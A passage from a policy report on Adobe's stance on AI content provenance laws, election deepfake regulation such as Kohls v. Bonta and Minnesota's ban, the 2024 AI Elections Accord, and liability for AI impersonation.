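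The act will not apply to systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029. Disability Rights California won this exemption after warning that some people with conditions such as ALS speak through AI voice tools. A mark on their speech could misrepresent their own words as synthetic and reveal a disability.

Wicks's AB 2713, signed on the same day, revised the platform duties before they took effect. One way platforms could share provenance data under AB 853 was to let users download the content with the data attached. Copyright owners had privately complained about this method because they feared it would encourage piracy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). Under AB 2713, platforms that choose this method provide the data alone, in a format that people cannot easily attach to unrelated content.

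AB 2713 also extended the ban on stripping to files that users download from a platform. The final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires platforms to look for provenance data "otherwise associated with" content, as well as data inside the file. This wording appears to cover the online copies that the CAI's durable credentials rely on. But platforms need not keep or display personal information, so a photographer's name may still disappear.

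The committee's April analysis did not list Adobe or anyone else as a supporter or opponent of AB 2713. The Assembly gave the bill its final approval by 78 votes to none, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026).

### Virginia, Washington and federal law

Adobe's lobbying was more visible in Virginia. On 22 January 2025, Nick Gatz testified for the company in favour of HB 2121, a provenance bill, and emphasised its requirement to retain provenance data. Adobe has made similar requests elsewhere. Legislators sent the bill for further study.

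Washington's legislature went further and adopted HB 1170. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy said the bill mirrors California's act, including the visible labels that SB 1000 later removed. AI developers that serve both states may therefore still have to offer them. The resemblance shows that California's act has served as a model, but is not evidence that Adobe lobbied in Washington.

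These differences between states give companies a reason to want a single federal law, as the TechNet coalition did in 2024. Adobe's support for AB 3211 and HB 2121 shows that it was willing to accept state rules in the meantime, but not whether it would want Congress to override them.

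## Where does Adobe stand on election deepfakes and impersonation?

Adobe wants election campaigns to attach provenance data to their material, and it wants the law to hold people liable when they use AI to deceive. It has said far less about the election deepfake laws that states have passed, most of which require a disclaimer or ban certain fakes. Adobe does not appear to have publicly endorsed any of these laws by name.

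### What the states have done

Maryland became the 30th state with an election deepfake law in May 2026, according to Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Louisiana followed in June, according to the consumer group's state-by-state *Tracker*, which would make 31.

Most states that regulate election deepfakes rely on disclosure. According to WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*, for example, California's AB 2355 makes political committees add the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counted 28 states with election deepfake laws in January 2026. Most of these laws exempted material that carried a disclosure, and more than half applied only during a set period before an election.

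Minnesota bans some deepfakes even if they are labeled. Anyone who shares a deepfake there within 90 days of an election commits a crime if they know it is a deepfake and intend to harm a candidate's reputation or influence the result, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

California's AB 2655 required large online platforms to look for materially deceptive election content and block it during the 120 days before a vote, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2655*. Candidates and election officials could ask a court to order a platform to comply.

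The TechNet coalition and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) asked the governor in a letter to veto AB 2655. They argued that platforms could not reliably identify manipulated content and would remove lawful political speech to avoid liability. They preferred AB 2355 because it dealt with the people who made misleading material. SIIA's account of the letter does not mention Adobe.

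### Kohls v. Bonta

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a parody in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video, and on 17 September he signed AB 2655 and AB 2839. AB 2839 barred people from knowingly distributing deceptive content about candidates and required labels on parody. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The social network X and the satirical site The Babylon Bee filed their own challenges, which the court considered with his.

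Judge John Mendez ruled against both laws in August 2025, on different grounds. He held that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* records that he declined to decide the free-speech arguments against AB 2655.

Mendez struck down AB 2839 on free-speech grounds, finding that it "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", according to the Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says he faulted California for resorting to censorship instead of fact-checking and counter-speech, and thought a compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, partly because the state could not say whether Kohls's video broke it.

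California appealed in September 2025. Both sides had filed briefs by March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled. In their brief, the plaintiffs defended the Section 230 ruling and argued that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment.

The case did not involve AB 2355, but disclaimer laws are also vulnerable to constitutional challenges. In September 2026, a federal judge found that Montana's law requiring disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content was probably unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

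Minnesota's ban remains in force. A federal appeals court refused to suspend it in February 2026, largely because the state legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). In a separate case that X brought, a judge rejected the company's Section 230 argument without deciding its free-speech claim.

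### What Adobe has asked for

Parsons's 2023 statement to the Senate forum is still the clearest account of Adobe's position on elections. He asked Congress to consider requiring campaigns to put Content Credentials on their online communications. Adobe had already asked the Federal Election Commission to require them, or something similar, on all federal campaign material. Parsons also wanted federal agencies to encourage state and local governments to "use and require provenance in election campaign content". Adobe was therefore open to state rules on elections, but Parsons did not name a bill.

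His proposal would still have allowed campaigns to publish fakes, but viewers could have checked how the campaigns had made them. Unlike disclaimers, credentials would also have appeared on genuine campaign photographs. Parsons said that with this approach "tech companies and governments will not be the arbiters of truth". California faced this problem in *Kohls*, where it had to defend a law that depended on deciding which videos were deceptive. A compulsory credential could still face a free-speech challenge because it forces campaigns to disclose information. But it would apply to campaigns rather than to parodists like Kohls, and a small icon would interfere with a video much less than a prominent disclaimer.

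On 19 September 2024, the FEC closed the petition on which Adobe had commented and did not start writing a rule. Commissioner Cooksey said the reasons included the agency's lack of clear legal authority and technical expertise, as well as constitutional concerns. Parsons had argued that the FEC's power over fraudulent misrepresentation in campaigns gave it a role.

Adobe came closest to supporting disclaimers in 2024, when another federal agency, the Federal Communications Commission, proposed that radio and television stations disclose the use of AI in political ads. Adobe supported the plan and asked the commission to build Content Credentials into it, according to Radio Ink's *Adobe Advocates For FCC AI Ad Disclosure Rule, With A Catch* (2024). Broadcasters objected to the burden. Adobe's support shows that it did not object in principle to telling viewers about AI in political ads, at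 least if its preferred technology was part of the system.

Adobe has made no comparable statement on a state election law. On 18 September 2024, the day after Newsom signed AB 2655 and AB 2839, Adobe (2024) published a survey on election misinformation. Alongside it, Jace Johnson, Adobe's head of public policy, called for widespread adoption of tools like Content Credentials but mentioned neither law. In Virginia, the legislature passed two election deepfake bills in early 2025, which the governor vetoed, but Adobe testified that January for a different bill, HB 2121, on provenance. Adobe did say that AB 3211 mattered in an election year, but that was a general provenance bill.

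In a survey that Adobe (2024) released in April, 78% of US respondents thought candidates should not be allowed to use generative AI in promotional material. The respondents came from an opt-in panel, so the figure may not represent the public. Adobe also did not endorse this ban. Its general counsel, Dana Rao, responded to the survey by recommending education and Content Credentials. A ban would have stopped candidates from using products that Adobe sells.

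### The 2024 accord

In February 2024, Adobe and 19 other companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and X, signed a voluntary accord on election deepfakes at the Munich Security Conference. The AI Elections Accord's *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covered AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively faked candidates or election officials, or gave voters false information about how to vote. The companies made eight commitments, including to develop protective technology, assess their models for election risks, look for deceptive content on their services and tell the public what they were doing.

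The accord did not commit Adobe to supporting any law, and nobody could enforce it. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center said the accord's language was weaker than one might have expected, according to PBS News' *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*.

A year later the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, published a scorecard comparing the companies' reports with their promises. It judged that Adobe had met four commitments, partly met three and missed one. Adobe did well on provenance technology, cooperation with other companies, outreach and public education. It had worked with both the Democratic and Republican national committees to promote Content Credentials. But it had reported nothing about assessing its models for election risks, and the Brennan Center found no Adobe policy that directly addressed elections or misinformation.

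These ratings are based on what companies reported, which the reviewers did not verify. Adobe sent nothing in response to the Brennan Center's own request in December 2024, so it may not have received credit for work it had done. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) concluded that such pledges could not replace enforceable rules.

The scorecard also shows that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, went further. It told Senator Mark Warner that it backed specific bills against deceptive election content, and it blocked users from cloning the voices of active political candidates. The scorecard records neither step for Adobe.

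### What credentials can do in an election

Credentials are most useful for a campaign that wants voters to know a video is really its own. They could also reveal a campaign's use of AI against an opponent, if the campaign complies with a duty to disclose it. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released AI-generated videos of a sitting senator and a Senate candidate, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). Under the rule Parsons proposed, those videos would have carried a record of how the committee made them.

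A person who wants to deceive voters anonymously has no reason to attach a credential. They can use a tool that does not add one, or strip it afterward. Parsons told the Senate that Adobe's Verify website could sometimes recover a stripped credential, but few voters are likely to check. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, someone used a clone of President Biden's voice in automated phone calls, which gave recipients no credential icon to click.

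A missing credential does not show that a file is fake, either. Suppose a waiter films a candidate making an offensive remark at a private dinner, using a phone that does not add credentials. The video is real, but it looks no different from an uncredentialed forgery, and the candidate can cite the missing credentials as a reason to doubt it. If voters have learned to be sceptical of files without credentials, as Parsons hoped, they may believe the candidate.

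An honest campaign's video can also end up looking like any other file, because platforms may remove its credentials until January 2027, when California's ban on knowingly stripping provenance data begins.

A campaign's video can mislead even with its credentials intact. Parsons told Quartz (2024) that the Content Credentials symbol does not mark content as "good, true, or false". He also said that no single countermeasure was a "silver bullet" and that government would have to play a part.

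### Who should be liable

Adobe places responsibility for deepfakes on the person who uses them to deceive. Parsons said in 2023 that anyone who creates content to deceive the public "can be held liable for the misuse of digital editing technology", though he did not say under which law. This position resembles Minnesota's ban, which also depends on what the person knew and intended, but differs from AB 2655, which made platforms responsible for blocking other people's fakes. Adobe wants platforms to preserve credentials, which does not require them to judge whether a video is deceptive.

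Adobe has applied the same principle to artists. In 2023 it proposed a federal anti-impersonation right against people who deliberately use AI to impersonate an artist for gain. In June 2026 it backed the CREATOR Act, a bipartisan House bill with a similar aim. Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* says the bill would let visual artists seek damages from anyone who knowingly used AI to imitate their signature style commercially, and demand that they stop. It would not restrict parody, fan work, ordinary artistic influence or broad AI research and development.

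Neither proposal would do much about election deepfakes. The CREATOR Act protects a visual artist's style, but political deepfakes usually copy a candidate's face or voice, and the people who make them are usually trying to win votes rather than sell something.

One objection to this approach is that it spares the companies that sell the tools, including Adobe. In its case for the bill, Adobe says that AI lets anyone flood the market with imitations "at zero cost, in seconds". If so, an artist might have to pursue thousands of users, many of them anonymous or too poor to pay damages, while the company that supplied the generator kept its subscription fees. A toolmaker is easier to find and can prevent some misuse, as ElevenLabs does with candidates' voices.

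Adobe replies that the bill protects artists "without inhibiting innovation" because it targets the bad actor and leaves AI development alone. This is a good argument, since the same image generator can make a forgery, a parody or a harmless birthday card, and its developer often cannot tell which the user intends. Liability for every misuse would push developers to block much lawful work. But this does not justify exempting a developer that knows about persistent misuse and could easily prevent it.

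Adobe's own example complicates a simple division between bad users and innocent toolmakers, because the imitator was an AI company. Fabiola Lara, an illustrator in Philadelphia, said an AI platform approached her with imitations of her work to show off its technology. As Adobe describes the bill, such a company might be liable for using the imitations commercially, but probably not for selling customers the tools to make more.

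Adobe does support some legal duties for AI developers. It backed AB 3211, which would have fined developers that failed to mark their output, but would not have held them responsible for what customers did with the pictures.

Minnesota has gone further with "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. Its 2026 ban is unusual because it targets the technology provider, as a guest explained on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026). The legislature passed it with one dissenting vote. Elon Musk's xAI sued, and a federal judge has twice refused to block the law, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). In the second ruling the judge stressed that xAI had been slow to act, so the law's constitutionality is still undecided. Provider liability is also easier to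 justify for nudification than for political imagery or artistic style, because nudification has far fewer legitimate uses.

Senator Warner has suggested measures short of legal liability. In a March 2026 letter to Adobe's chief executive, Warner (2026) asked the company to give impersonation victims a way to report content, look for impersonation campaigns that used its products, and share its detection methods. He also asked for prominent visible watermarks alongside Content Credentials. These requests would make Adobe partly responsible for policing how its tools are used, a task its own proposals leave mainly to the courts. Adobe does not appear to have published a reply.
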